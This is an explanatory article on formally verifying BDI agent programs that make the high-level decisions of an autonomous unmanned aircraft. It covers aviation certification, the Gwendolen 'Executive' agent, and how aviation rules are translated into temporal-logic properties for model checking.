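# Verifying and certifying BDI agent controllers for autonomous aircraft, and the role of explainable decision traces

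## Certifying an aircraft that makes its own decisions

A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicitly stored beliefs about the current situation, desires (the outcomes it is to bring about) and intentions (the courses of action it has committed to). From 2011 onwards, computer scientists and aerospace engineers at the University of Liverpool and its partner institutions proposed such agents for unmanned aircraft. The agent would make a pilot's high-level decisions, such as when to taxi, contact air traffic control or turn away from another aircraft, while conventional flight control software would still operate the engine controls and control surfaces. Certification was a main reason for choosing BDI agents. Before a new type of aircraft can fly routinely among other traffic, a regulator has to accept evidence that it meets the safety rules. The established forms of evidence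 concern the machine and cover very little of how its pilot makes decisions.

### What certification covers

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and describes the assessment as legal rather than scientific. For aircraft, the body is an aviation authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), or the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in the United Kingdom. The manufacturer submits evidence about a new type of aircraft. Once the authority is satisfied, it issues a type certificate, which permits that type to be used in civil airspace.

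Much of this evidence is about failure. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) describes the central requirement, paragraph 1309 of the European certification specifications, which says that the worse a failure's consequences are, the rarer it must be. The tolerable probability per flight hour is below one in a thousand for a minor failure, one in 100,000 for a major failure, one in ten million for a hazardous failure and one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. The same principle applies to software through its assurance level, the rigour that regulators demand of its development. The severity of a possible failure determines the level, and the strictest, Level A, is typically for subsystems that are fundamentally safety-critical.

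These requirements deal with whether an aircraft is "safe to fly". Patchett and colleagues distinguish this from whether it is "flown safely", which concerns flight procedures and operations. In manned aviation, the manufacturer shows that the aircraft is safe to fly, and a licensed pilot flies it safely.

### The gap that the pilot leaves

An aircraft manufacturer does not have to certify the pilot, because the certification route for manned aircraft assumes a suitably qualified crew (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011, *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). When software replaces that crew, the manufacturer has to show that the software does not endanger the aircraft or other airspace users. In 2011, regulators had not yet formalised an acceptable way to show this.

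The gap affects both operating rules and safety assessment methods. Operating rules tell pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft, which assumes a person is looking out of a window. The usual safety assessment considers whether a system might perform each function when it should not, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it incorrectly. Patchett and colleagues observe that this analysis reveals little about the decisions pilots used to make, because nobody certifies those decisions in a manned aircraft. Even paragraph 1309 fits unmanned aircraft awkwardly, because its main purpose is to keep passenger aircraft in the air or land them safely. The designer of an aircraft with nobody on board might reasonably plan for it to crash where it can hurt no one.

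A remote pilot only partly solves the problem of certifying an aircraft that makes its own decisions. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2011 treated a remote pilot as essential for any unmanned aircraft flying near others, and the Liverpool studies assume that this pilot can take over at any moment. If the radio link fails, though, the aircraft's software has to make the decisions until the link returns. UK law defines "autonomous operation" as flight in which a remote pilot is unable to intervene. An aircraft with a working pilot override is therefore not operating autonomously, but one that has lost its link may be, even though the software is the same in both cases.

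There was also a deadlock. Manufacturers wanted settled rules before they invested in an autonomous aircraft, and regulators wanted to examine such an aircraft before they wrote the rules. The guidance that did exist in the UK was the CAA's CAP 722, in its edition of April 2010. According to Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, it set three tests for an unmanned aircraft in civil airspace:

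- it must be no less safe than a manned aircraft;
- it must be equivalent to a manned aircraft in its behaviour;
- it must be transparent to other airspace users and to existing infrastructure such as air traffic control.

"Transparent" here means that air traffic controllers and other pilots should be able to deal with the aircraft as they would with any other, not that its software is readable. A decision-making agent most directly affects equivalence of behaviour, which is also the hardest of the tests to define because no document fully describes how a competent pilot behaves.

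The *AC377 Safety Intent White Paper* from the standards organisation ASTM International holds that the safety intent behind the airworthiness rules does not depend on whether a person or a system carries out a given task. On this view, an applicant can meet that intent by showing what the aircraft does. Eagleworks, a contractor that examined aircraft and pilot certification for the FAA, judged both the current and the proposed rules inadequate given what the technology can now do. The two positions are compatible because a rule's purpose may apply regardless of who or what flies the aircraft, even though its wording and the accepted ways of showing compliance still assume a human.

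### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) illustrates a BDI program with an agent whose goal is to eat. The agent believes that it has money and no food, and one of its plans applies to this goal and these beliefs. The plan is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. If the agent had believed that there was food in the house, the program would have looked for another plan. In an autonomous aircraft, the beliefs come from sensors and messages (an intruder is approaching, taxi clearance has arrived), and the goals concern the mission.

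The vocabulary of beliefs and desires is a convenience for programmers. Webster, Cameron and colleagues say that the architecture is metaphorical and that they do not attribute beliefs or desires in the human sense to the software. A belief is a database entry, and it may be false. People describe each other's behaviour in terms of what they think and want, so these categories are a natural way to write a decision procedure and, the group hopes, to read one.

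A neural network can also steer a vehicle without supervision, but its choices emerge from numerical weights in which an inspector will not find anything resembling a reason. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes such sub-symbolic systems from symbolic ones, which work with explicit statements and rules and are easier to inspect. He notes that somebody has to write those statements and rules, and that some problems, such as recognising an object in a camera image, are difficult to express in that form. For safety-critical systems, he therefore advises using symbolic programs for high-level decisions and sub-symbolic components only for the functions that suit them. The Liverpool design also keeps its high-level decisions symbolic.

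### Model checking and testing

A model checker automatically explores every reachable state of a program, or of a model of it, to check whether a stated property always holds. If a sensor can report either that an intruder is approaching or that none is, the checker follows the program down both branches, splits again at the next uncertain input, and continues until no branch is left. If a branch violates the property, the checker reports the steps that led there. Testing runs the program only in selected situations and, as Patchett and colleagues put it, gives no guarantee outside that sample. Exhaustive exploration can take a lot of computation because the number of branches grows exponentially, and twenty independent yes-or-no inputs yield more than a million combinations. The result also depends on the property and the model of the surroundings that the engineers supply. For example,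 if the model never produces a report of an intruder, the checker will find no fault in how the agent responds to one.

### The central claim

Webster, Cameron and colleagues argue for using BDI agents because "the reasons for high-level decisions in rational agents are explicit and explainable." "Rational agent" is their broader term for a program with explicit reasons for its choices, and BDI is the usual form. The quotation implies both that engineers can check the agent's decisions before flight and that people can obtain an explanation of them afterwards, but evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

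Checking before flight is possible because the beliefs, goals and plans are there in the program, so a property can refer to them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose to verify what the agent chooses and to leave aside what then happens in the world, which no model can capture exactly. They write the basic requirement as

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

or in words: if the agent believes that achieving φ will at some point lead to something bad, it will never intend φ. A proof of this kind separates an agent that knowingly takes a dangerous option from one that does so because its information was wrong. It offers no protection against the wrong information itself. An agent that has not registered an approaching aircraft can satisfy the formula perfectly and still collide.

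A controller can be model checked without being a BDI agent. In their 2011 study, Webster and colleagues first wrote a simple controller as a set of fixed reactions, without beliefs or goals. A standard model checker verified it against three rules from the UK Rules of the Air, taking milliseconds per rule. The BDI version satisfied the corresponding rules, but each check took minutes or hours. However, the BDI version gave the group a more natural way to program complicated behaviour, such as responding to which way the other aircraft seems about to turn. It also let them state properties about why the agent acts as well as what it does.

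The promised explanation is an account of why the system acted as it did. In their 2020 framework, Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have had a false belief about the limit, or it may have "judged" that speeding for a moment was the only way to avoid an accident. The two cases look identical from outside, but an investigator would treat them very differently. A BDI program stores beliefs and goals separately, so a record of its internal state at the time could show which case occurred. Without such a record, the investigator would have to reconstruct the reasons.

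One incident in the 2014 study gives some support to both promises. The model checker found that the agent could keep an out-of-date belief about its fuel level alongside a new one. Simulated flights had missed the fault because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. The researchers printed out the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at the point of failure and traced the cause to a missing instruction in one of the plans. This is good evidence that explicit reasons help programmers, but weaker evidence that they provide the kind of explanation an accident investigator or air traffic controller would need, because the people who read the printout had the program's code and knew how it worked. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) goes further and asserts that explicit reasoning assists acceptance, which is a prediction about people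 that a model checker cannot confirm.

### Examining the agent like a pilot

A pilot has to show sound decision-making to obtain a licence. The Liverpool group suggests that an applicant seeking certification for an agent should similarly show that the agent makes the decisions a human pilot should make, starting with those the Rules of the Air prescribe. In their 2013 article, Fisher and colleagues also propose holding the agent to the standard of judgement we apply to people. We regard a person as behaving safely if they have considered the information available to them and competently made the safest choice they could see.

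In some respects, an agent is a better candidate for certification than a human pilot. A safety case for a manned aircraft usually assumes that the pilot means well without examining this further, while an analyst can examine each of an agent's choices. Patchett and colleagues add that manufacturers evaluate manned aircraft with highly trained test pilots, whose decisions may not resemble those of airline pilots on ordinary flights. With an agent, evaluators can examine the same program that will fly the aircraft.

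The 2020 framework turns the comparison into a procedure. Regulators would examine what a licence assesses, what unstated assumptions it rests on, which laws apply and when a pilot may justifiably depart from them, and how far the cockpit's design depends on a human occupant. Some parts of the pilot's examination would still apply, with changes. A written paper on procedures is a fair test of a person, but software could store every answer without being able to apply any, so the examiner would need to use scenarios or formal verification instead. Regulators can drop the checks on a candidate's temperament.

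The difficulty is that a pilot's licence relies on general human competence that examiners do not test. They do not ask whether a candidate would prefer to survive the flight, knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, or would notice that a wing had come off. Pilots can also tell that a noise is bad even if they have never heard it before. Fisher and colleagues cite a real flight on which an engine exploded and set off a long series of apparently unrelated alerts; the pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. In software, somebody has to identify each piece of this competence, write it into the program and state it as a property before a model checker can test it.

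The UK Rules of the Air ran to about 15,000 words in the edition Webster and colleagues used in 2011, and some depend on notions such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), which reviews the Liverpool work, describes formalising them in full as impracticable. Webster and colleagues claim only that conformity with the rules would be one piece of evidence in an application.

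The thesis *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* analyses flight-test data from an autonomous aircraft performing one such task. The aircraft completed the task under controlled conditions, but could not when it met conditions that nobody had anticipated, of the sort in which a pilot falls back on judgement. A BDI agent can fail in the same way however thoroughly engineers have checked its plans, because those plans only cover events that its programmer thought to include.

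## How a BDI program makes an aircraft's decisions

The agent is the top layer of three in the aircraft's control system. The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes the sensors, the engine and the control surfaces. The middle layer is a continuous control system, such as an autopilot, which makes constant small corrections to hold the aircraft on course. The agent makes occasional choices that give the autopilot a new task. According to Fisher and colleagues, an autopilot can fly to a destination by itself once the agent has chosen one. The agent acts again only if the destination changes, something fails or an unexpected situation arises.

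Engineers could combine the choices and the corrections in a single model, traditionally a hybrid automaton, which has separate equations of motion for each mode of operation and conditions for switching between modes. According to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, this works poorly when the decisions are complicated, because engineers may have to spread one logical step over several modes. Extracting a readable account of why the system made a decision is also hard. Keeping the agent separate avoids both problems but requires something to translate between the agent's logic and the control system's numbers.

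### From measurements to beliefs

Webster and colleagues give the example of a sensor that detects an aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8° at 161.3 knots. A programmer could store this in at least three ways:

- precisely, as `aircraft(541.2, 220.8, 161.3)`;
- rounded, as `aircraft(540, 220, 160)`;
- as the bare conclusion `safeSeparationFrom(aircraft)`.

The bare conclusion, `safeSeparationFrom(aircraft)`, is the easiest for a plan to use. It also stays the same as the other aircraft moves from 541 to 600 feet away, so the agent has far fewer distinct situations to handle. However, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as safe. Elsewhere in the same study, the group uses a minimum of 500 feet, which the aircraft in the example exceeds by 41.2 feet, a distance it covers in about 0.15 seconds. The belief records neither this margin nor the heading and speed needed to tell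 how long it will last.

Agents rarely work with exact sensor values. Fisher and colleagues explain that the control system usually detects when a value crosses a threshold and then alerts the agent, which receives only a yes or a no.

In the satellite design in *Practical Verification*, a separate component called the abstraction engine does this translation. It might turn the control system's thruster fuel pressure reading of 65.3 into the agent's belief that a thruster is broken. It also converts the agent's instructions into a form that the control system can use. The researchers ran this design on several satellites in a hardware test facility, and applied the same separation to a simpler example in which search-and-rescue robots look for survivors in rubble. The aircraft studies have no component called an abstraction engine, and their sensor subsystems do the translation instead.

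### What a Gwendolen program contains

The Executive, the most developed of the Liverpool aircraft agents, commands a simulated unmanned aircraft called VEC123. The group wrote the Executive in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. Dennis and Farwer introduced the language in their 2008 paper *Gwendolen* to test a toolkit for model checking agent programs, and said they did not intend it for actual programming. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* traces the older ideas behind the language to the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman.

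A Gwendolen program consists of a name for the agent, an environment, some initial beliefs and goals, and a list of plans. The environment is Java code that supplies the agent's inputs and carries out its actions. Each plan has the form

`event : guard <- deeds`

The event is a change that can set the plan off, such as a new belief, a new goal or a message. The guard lists conditions on the agent's beliefs and goals. If they all hold, the agent can work through the deeds, which may add or delete beliefs, adopt goals, send messages or act on the environment. One of the Executive's start-up plans, with the notation slightly simplified, is:

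`+!missionComplete : {B flightPhase(unknown), not B connectionOk} <- send(env, connect)`

The plus sign marks an addition, the exclamation mark a goal and the letter B a belief. The plan applies when the agent adopts the goal of completing its mission, believes that its flight phase is unknown, and does not believe that it has a working connection to its environment. The agent then sends a message to connect. The last condition holds even if the agent has no information about the connection. That is harmless here, but wherever a guard tests for a missing belief, the programmer has to consider whether it is safe to act on a lack of information.

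Webster and colleagues list three types of goal. A perform goal is a job to do once. The agent finds a plan and drops the goal when it has finished the deeds, whatever the result. An achieve goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and it lasts until the agent believes that state has been reached. If a plan finishes without producing that belief, the agent looks for a plan again. A maintain goal is a condition to preserve, so the agent acts on it only when it stops believing the condition holds.

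The Executive begins with a perform goal, `startup`. The plan for this goal has a single deed, adopting the achieve goal `missionComplete`, which stays in force for the whole flight. Maintain goals seem to have been little used in practice. Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, recognises only achieve and perform goals, and none of the plans that Webster and colleagues print uses a maintain goal. The Executive keeps clear of other aircraft using plans that respond to alerts, although a maintain goal would be the obvious way to express a standing duty like this.

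### The reasoning cycle

A Gwendolen agent repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs. It keeps its unfinished work in intentions, each of which is a stack of deeds together with the events that led to them. The formal definition starts the cycle with the choice of an intention, but it is easier to follow from the arrival of new information:

1. The agent collects new sensor readings and messages. In Dennis and Farwer's definition, a reading does not change the agent's beliefs immediately. It creates an intention to change them, so a programmer can add a plan that first considers how reliable the information is.
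2. The agent processes this intention and adds the belief to its database, or deletes one that no longer holds. The change is itself an event, and it starts a new intention that has no plan yet.
3. The agent selects an intention to work on. By default, it takes the most recent one that is not waiting for something.
4. The agent compares the event at the top of that intention with its list of plans, and picks out every plan that matches the event and has a guard that holds.
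5. The agent commits to one of those plans, by default the earliest in the list, and puts its deeds on the stack.
6. The agent carries out the top deed and returns to collecting information.

A sensor reading therefore goes through the cycle more than once, first to become a belief and then to trigger a plan.

Some of these details matter for safety. The agent takes the earliest plan that applies, so swapping two plans in the list can change what the aircraft does. It also carries out one deed at a time, so it could switch to another intention halfway through a plan, for example after telling the flight control system about a new flight phase but before updating its own belief. Gwendolen programmers prevent this by putting a lock at the start of a group of deeds and an unlock at the end, which makes the agent complete the group before it does anything else.

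Sometimes no plan applies to an event. If the event is a new goal, the agent registers a problem, and the programmer can write another plan to handle it. If the event is a change of belief, the agent ignores it. Dennis argues that most changes of belief need no response, which is reasonable for a general-purpose language. But in an aircraft, the agent can correctly believe that there is a hazard and do nothing, because no plan for that event has a guard that holds at that moment.

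### The Executive and its subsystems

The Executive takes VEC123 through eleven flight phases: waiting at the airport ramp, taxiing, holding before the runway, lining up, lined up and ready, take-off, cruise, emergency avoid, approach, landing and stopping, and taxiing to the ramp at the destination. The current phase is one of the agent's beliefs. Many guards refer to it, so the same event can lead to different actions on the ground and in the air.

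Seven subsystems connect the Executive to the rest of the aircraft and the outside world:

- the air traffic control link passes messages to and from controllers;
- the detect-and-avoid sensor reports nearby aircraft that could be a danger;
- the environment subsystem reports bad weather, closed airspace and other notices;
- the fuel subsystem reports the fuel level;
- the navigation subsystem reports the aircraft's position;
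- the route planner generates routes;
- the vehicle subsystem reports on the health of the aircraft's systems and keeps track of the flight phase.

The Executive polls these subsystems, requesting information from each in turn instead of letting them all send messages at any time. Webster and colleagues chose polling after considering alternatives because it stops a flood of messages from overwhelming the agent and reduces the number of states that a model checker has to explore. For example, seven messages can arrive in 5,040 different orders, which a fixed sequence reduces to one.

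The disadvantage is that the Executive cannot form a belief about an intruder until it next polls the detect-and-avoid sensor. It polls the sensor only in the cruise and emergency-avoid phases, which Webster and colleagues describe as the airborne ones. An aircraft on approach is also airborne, but this version of the Executive could not form a belief about an intruder in that phase.

The plans for the start of a mission show how guards put actions in order. The Executive requests the flight phase from the vehicle subsystem, then the fuel level, the position, taxi clearance from air traffic control and finally a taxi route from the planner. After asking for the fuel level, it records the belief that it is waiting for an answer. The guard of the next plan requires both this belief and the answer. If the answer has not arrived, a different plan applies and the Executive keeps polling. The guard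 on the taxi route request requires the belief that air traffic control has given clearance, so the Executive cannot request a route without it.

### A head-on encounter

An earlier version of the Executive had 23 plans and eight flight phases. In *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues print the two plans it used to respond to an aircraft approaching head-on. In their scenario, VEC123 is cruising straight and level through simulated UK airspace when a single intruder approaches from ahead and does not change course. The Rules of the Air require an aircraft in this situation to turn right.

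The detect-and-avoid sensor detects the intruder at 20,000 feet, and the agent acquires the belief `intruderHeadOnAlertOn`. The plan for this event has the guard `B flightPhase(X)`. Because X is a variable, the guard holds if the agent believes it is in some flight phase, and X takes the value of that phase, here `cruise`. The agent stores this value so that it can return to that phase afterwards. The table shows the whole encounter.

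| Moment | Beliefs that matter | Goal | Guard | Deeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | `flightPhase(cruise)` | Complete the mission | None to test | None |
| The alert comes on | `flightPhase(cruise)`, `intruderHeadOnAlertOn` | Complete the mission | The agent believes that it is in some phase X (X = cruise) | Delete the alert; add `flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)`; add `store(cruise)`; send `emergencyAvoidOn` to the flight control system |
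| Turning right | `flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)`, `store(cruise)` | Complete the mission | None to test | None |
| The alert goes off | `flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)`, `store(cruise)`, `intruderHeadOnAlertOff` | Complete the mission | The agent believes that it is in the emergency-avoid phase and has stored some phase X (X = cruise) | Delete the alert; add `flightPhase(cruise)`; delete `store(cruise)`; send `emergencyAvoidOff` to the flight control system |
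| Cruising again | `flightPhase(cruise)` | Complete the mission | None to test | None |

The agent makes two decisions during the encounter. Between them, the flight control system turns the aircraft right and keeps it clear of the intruder. After the second, the system turns the aircraft left to resume its route. In both plans, locks prevent anything from interrupting the sequence of deeds.

The agent keeps the same goal throughout and never adopts one of avoiding a collision, because the alert triggers the plan directly. A record of the decision could therefore show the alert, the flight phase and the plan, but not an aim of avoiding a collision. The programmer had that reason for turning away in mind when writing the plan, but the program does not state it. This means a BDI program's reasons are not always explicit, which affects the explanations that engineers can generate from it.

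The two plans also contain a possible error. When the Executive moves from one taxiing phase to the next, the plan deletes the belief about the old phase and adds the new one. The plans for the head-on encounter add the new phase without deleting the old one. Taken literally, they would leave the agent believing, both while it avoids the intruder and afterwards, that it is cruising and in an emergency. The published listing may leave out a deed, or an unprinted plan may remove the old belief. Either way, a reader can find the discrepancy by comparing a few lines of the program. The model checker found a fault of the same type in 2012, an out-of-date belief about fuel.

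### Which decisions belong to the agent

The Executive sends a message to begin emergency avoidance, and other software chooses the manoeuvre, so neither plan mentions turning right. In the 2014 version, the route planner calculates a path to the right and around the intruder, and the flight control system follows it. The Executive's response is the same whichever direction the intruder comes from. The agent in the group's first study did have a belief about the direction of its turn, and the group could check that it was to the right. The later design moved this part of a pilot's decision out of the agent.

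The same division applies to the rest of the flight. Besides taxiing and radio calls, the Executive decides when to change flight phase and whether to accept a route. The planner works out the route from the aircraft's position, destination and fuel level. The Executive receives only a summary, such as the belief `route(cruise, 0, 200, 100, 80)`, which contains the type of route, an identifying number and values for time, fuel and safety. It can reject a route that needs too much fuel, but it cannot check whether the path crosses a mountain. The flight control system takes a command such as a heading of 210° and calculates how to move the control surfaces to turn the aircraft onto it.

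The main advantage of this division is that the program making the high-level decisions is small and symbolic. An engineer can read a plan and see under what conditions the aircraft will abandon its cruise, without understanding the aerodynamics. A model checker can explore the two possible values of an alert rather than every possible position of another aircraft. According to *Practical Verification*, the division also reduces the amount of code, because engineers describe the factors that matter to a decision instead of specifying a response to every configuration of the system. The group can replace a sensor model with a more detailed one or remove a subsystem, for example to study how the Executive behaves without air traffic control.

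The drawback is that the agent's decisions are only as good as the translation that produces its beliefs, and other components make some of the hardest judgements. A pilot who saw the intruder would judge whether it was a threat, decide to avoid it and choose which way to turn. In VEC123, the sensor subsystem determines whether there is a threat, the agent decides only that an alert calls for avoidance, and the planner determines the direction of the turn.

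Webster and colleagues explain that the simulation's placeholder sensor detected any aircraft within 20,000 feet without checking whether that aircraft was on a collision course. This was enough for a scenario with one intruder that always approached head-on. In busier airspace, though, the agent could believe `intruderHeadOnAlertOn` because of an aircraft that was flying away, and an inspector who had only the agent's plans could not detect the error.

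## Turning the Rules of the Air and airmanship into formal requirements

Before a model checker can test whether the Executive obeys a rule, someone has to write the rule as a formula about the Executive. The Rules of the Air cover what a pilot must do with an aircraft, whereas the Executive's program contains beliefs, goals and messages to subsystems. The person writing the formula has to decide which of these count as obeying the rule. If that decision is wrong, the checker can report success even though the aircraft breaks the rule.

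### The property language

The Liverpool group writes its properties in linear temporal logic, which describes how the truth of a statement changes as a program runs. The logic treats time as a sequence of program states and does not measure it in seconds or minutes. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), the model checker for agent programs, adds operators for what an agent believes, wants, intends and does.

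| Written | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| `□p` | always | p is true now and at every later point |
| `◇p` | eventually | p is true now or at some later point |
| `p U q` | until | p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true |
| `p R q` | release | q stays true up to the point where p becomes true, which may never come |
| `B p` | believes | the agent believes p |
| `G p` | has the goal | the agent has p as a goal |
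| `I p` | intends | the agent intends p |
| `A p` | does | the agent carries out the action p |

The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and ⇒ stand for "not", "and", "or" and "implies". Engineers can combine the operators. For example, `□◇p` means that p keeps becoming true again however long the program runs, and `□(p ⇒ ◇q)` means that whenever p is true, q is true then or later.

The language distinguishes facts from the agent's beliefs. The formula `taxying` would mean the aircraft is taxiing, and `B taxying` means the agent believes it is. Nearly every formula in the 2014 study is about beliefs.

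### Where the 23 properties came from

Webster and colleagues drew eight of their 23 properties from the Rules of the Air and the other fifteen from interviews with experts about airmanship, the conduct expected of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. They offer the airmanship properties as a representative sample. Each pairing of a requirement with a formula counts as one property. One formula is therefore counted three times because it represents three collision rules. The rule on keeping 500 feet away and the requirement about closed airspace are each counted twice because each has two formulas.

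Seven of the airmanship properties concern attention. The experts' requirement that a commander pay attention to instructions from air traffic control became `□◇B polled(atc)`, which means that the Executive keeps polling its air traffic control subsystem. The program periodically deletes its `polled` beliefs, because otherwise a single poll at the start of the flight would satisfy the formula permanently. The formula does not cover understanding the instructions or acting on them, which are also part of a pilot's paying attention.

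Another property uses the release operator:

`◇(B missionComplete R G completeMission)`

The Executive must at some point acquire the goal of completing its mission and keep that goal until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this is strict, because it does not allow the Executive to give up on a mission that has become impossible. A competent pilot sometimes should give up on such a mission. A companion property requires the Executive to stop trying once it believes the mission is complete. The group remarks that this is almost too obvious to state for a human commander, but that for an autonomous system even obvious requirements must be stated.

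The last of the 23 properties requires the Executive to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. Few pilots would call this airmanship, since it concerns how the program manages its beliefs, but it exposed the out-of-date fuel belief.

### Giving way to an oncoming aircraft

For the rule that aircraft meeting head-on must turn right, the 2014 property is:

`□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))`

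The formula requires that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it will eventually believe it is in the emergency-avoid phase. It specifies neither a turn nor a direction. Webster and colleagues consider it adequate because the planner then supplies the turn to the right. That accurately describes VEC123's design, but the formula would also hold if the planner always turned left, so nobody can claim that the aircraft obeys the rule until they have also verified the planner.

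The group's 2011 formula, `□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))`, was closer to the rule. It required the agent to believe that it was heading right whenever it believed that something was approaching. To test whether the check was useful, Webster and colleagues introduced a fault that made the agent turn right for the other aircraft and then left to follow its route, and checking this formula exposed the fault. A formula that mentions only the flight phase does not distinguish a right turn from a left one.

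The 2014 study uses the same formula for a rule that a commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when flying with air traffic control clearance. The formula handles clearance well because it applies whether or not the Executive has clearance. Webster and colleagues argue that changing the flight phase satisfies "all possible measures" because the design gives the Executive nothing else to do. By this reasoning, an aircraft that can do less complies more easily. The argument also seems too strong for VEC123 itself, as the Executive has a link to air traffic control and could report the danger.

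The formula fits least well with the third rule, which forbids flying so close to other aircraft that there is a danger of collision. The rule prohibits creating that danger, whereas the formula describes how the aircraft reacts once the danger exists. An aircraft could repeatedly fly towards others and turn away late, breaking the rule each time while still satisfying the formula. To address this, the group assumes that the sensor detects every intruder and that the planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft. If those assumptions hold, compliance depends mostly on the planner, and the verified property adds little.

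In all three cases, the formula ends with a belief about the flight phase. The plans described in the previous section change this belief and send the command to the flight control system in the same locked group of deeds. The formula does not require the Executive to send the command, although it could have included this check by using the operator `A`.

### Clearance to taxi

An aircraft may not taxi on an aerodrome without permission from the person in charge or from the air traffic unit on watch. This became:

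`□(B taxying ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)`

The Executive never believes that it is taxiing unless it also believes that it has clearance. The formula contains no "eventually", so the Executive cannot start to taxi and obtain its clearance on the way. Two more formulas of the same form cover lining up and taking off. Of the four requirements examined here, this one is closest to its source.

Webster and colleagues assume that the planner produces only routes for which the aircraft has clearance, and that the flight control system follows them correctly, so a plan to taxi does not lead to a take-off. Both assumptions are reasonable if someone tests those components. The formula also requires only that the Executive believes it has clearance, so an Executive that had misinterpreted a message from the air traffic controller would still satisfy it.

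However, the formula seems to omit taxiing after landing. The rule applies there too, but the program treats it as a separate phase, `taxyingDestination`, and the formula mentions only `taxying`. Webster and colleagues print the six plans that take the Executive from landing to the destination ramp. In these plans, the Executive requests its fuel level, position and a taxi route, but never clearance. Unless another plan obtains clearance, the aircraft's compliance after landing depends entirely on the assumption about the planner, and the checker would report no fault.

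### Fuel before taxiing

The experts said that a commander should check the current fuel level before starting to taxi. The property is:

`□(A send(planner, enactRoute, taxi, Num) ⇒ B fuel(taxi, level, M))`

Whenever the Executive instructs the planner to enact a taxi route, it has a belief about its fuel level. `Num` and `M` are variables, so the formula covers any route number and any amount of fuel. There are matching properties for the cruise and approach.

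This formula matches the wording accurately, because looking at the gauge counts as checking the fuel. But the purpose of the check is to find out whether there is enough fuel, and the formula would hold even if the Executive believed its tank was empty and set off anyway. Engineers could strengthen the formula by requiring the Executive to believe that it has at least the amount of fuel listed for the route.

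The word "current" causes a separate problem. Webster and colleagues consider the formula adequate as long as the fuel sensors work properly and do not report old levels. But in their own study, a faulty plan, rather than the sensors, left the agent with an out-of-date belief about its fuel. An agent with that fault could satisfy this property while relying on the wrong fuel level, so their justification needs a further assumption about the agent.

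### Closed airspace

A flight information service broadcasts advice to pilots, such as a warning of a smoke cloud that affects airspace within five nautical miles of a given point and up to 10,000 feet. The requirement is that the commander must re-plan any route affected by a notice of closure. If `Area` stands for the six details in the notice (a description, the region, latitude, longitude, radius and height), the weaker of the two properties is:

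`□(B env(fis, Area) ⇒ ◇B enactRoute(divert, Num))`

Whenever the Executive believes that it has received a notice, it will eventually believe that it has put a diversion into effect. The stronger version sets out the steps:

`□(B env(fis, Area) ⇒ ◇(A send(planner, reqRoute, fis, Area) ∧ ◇(B route(divert, Num) ∧ ◇A send(planner, enactRoute, divert, Num))))`

Here the Executive must request a new route from the planner, receive one, and then instruct the planner to use it. Because `Area` appears in both the notice and the request, the request must concern the closure given in the notice. Because `Num` appears twice, the Executive must use the route it received.

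The difference matters if a flight has more than one closure. "Eventually" includes the present, so a belief left over from an earlier diversion would satisfy the weaker formula as soon as a second notice arrived. A printout of the Executive's beliefs after one simulated landing shows such a leftover, `enactRoute(cruise, 0)`, although the cruise is over. The stronger formula requires a new request each time.

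Neither version includes the condition that the closure affects the route. Webster and colleagues leave that judgement to the environment subsystem, which they assume sends only relevant, true notices. They also assume that the planner returns valid routes. Under those assumptions, the stronger formula is a good translation of the Executive's part of the job. Whether the new route avoids the smoke depends on the planner.

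### Time without a clock

"Eventually" in the collision formula sets no deadline, so an Executive that changed its flight phase after a minute would still satisfy the formula. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 161 knots each, the speed in the sensor example of the previous section, close a gap of 20,000 feet in about 37 seconds, so they would already have met. The Executive's plan for an intruder takes only a few steps, so a long delay is unlikely once the alert has arrived, but checking the formula would not detect one.

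Webster and colleagues discuss a rule that an aircraft must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so" after landing. No ordinary temporal operator fits this phrase, so they suggest using either the operator for "in the next state", to express that the agent does not delay, or a model checker that supports time limits such as "within 5 seconds". *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* describes two logics with such limits, Metric Temporal Logic and Signal Temporal Logic. To use a time limit, though, engineers would need to know how long each step of the program takes on the aircraft's computer, and someone would have to choose the number of seconds, because the rule does not give one.

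"Always" can also make a formal requirement stricter than the original rule. One rule forbids an aircraft to begin a flight to a destination in a control zone if it cannot contact the destination by radio and the forecast for its arrival is visibility below 10 kilometres or cloud below 1,500 feet. In the formal version, an Executive that is waiting at the ramp and believes that these conditions hold must always remain at the ramp. Read literally, this forbids it to leave even after those conditions have passed, though the error is on the safe side.

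### Ambiguous and conflicting rules

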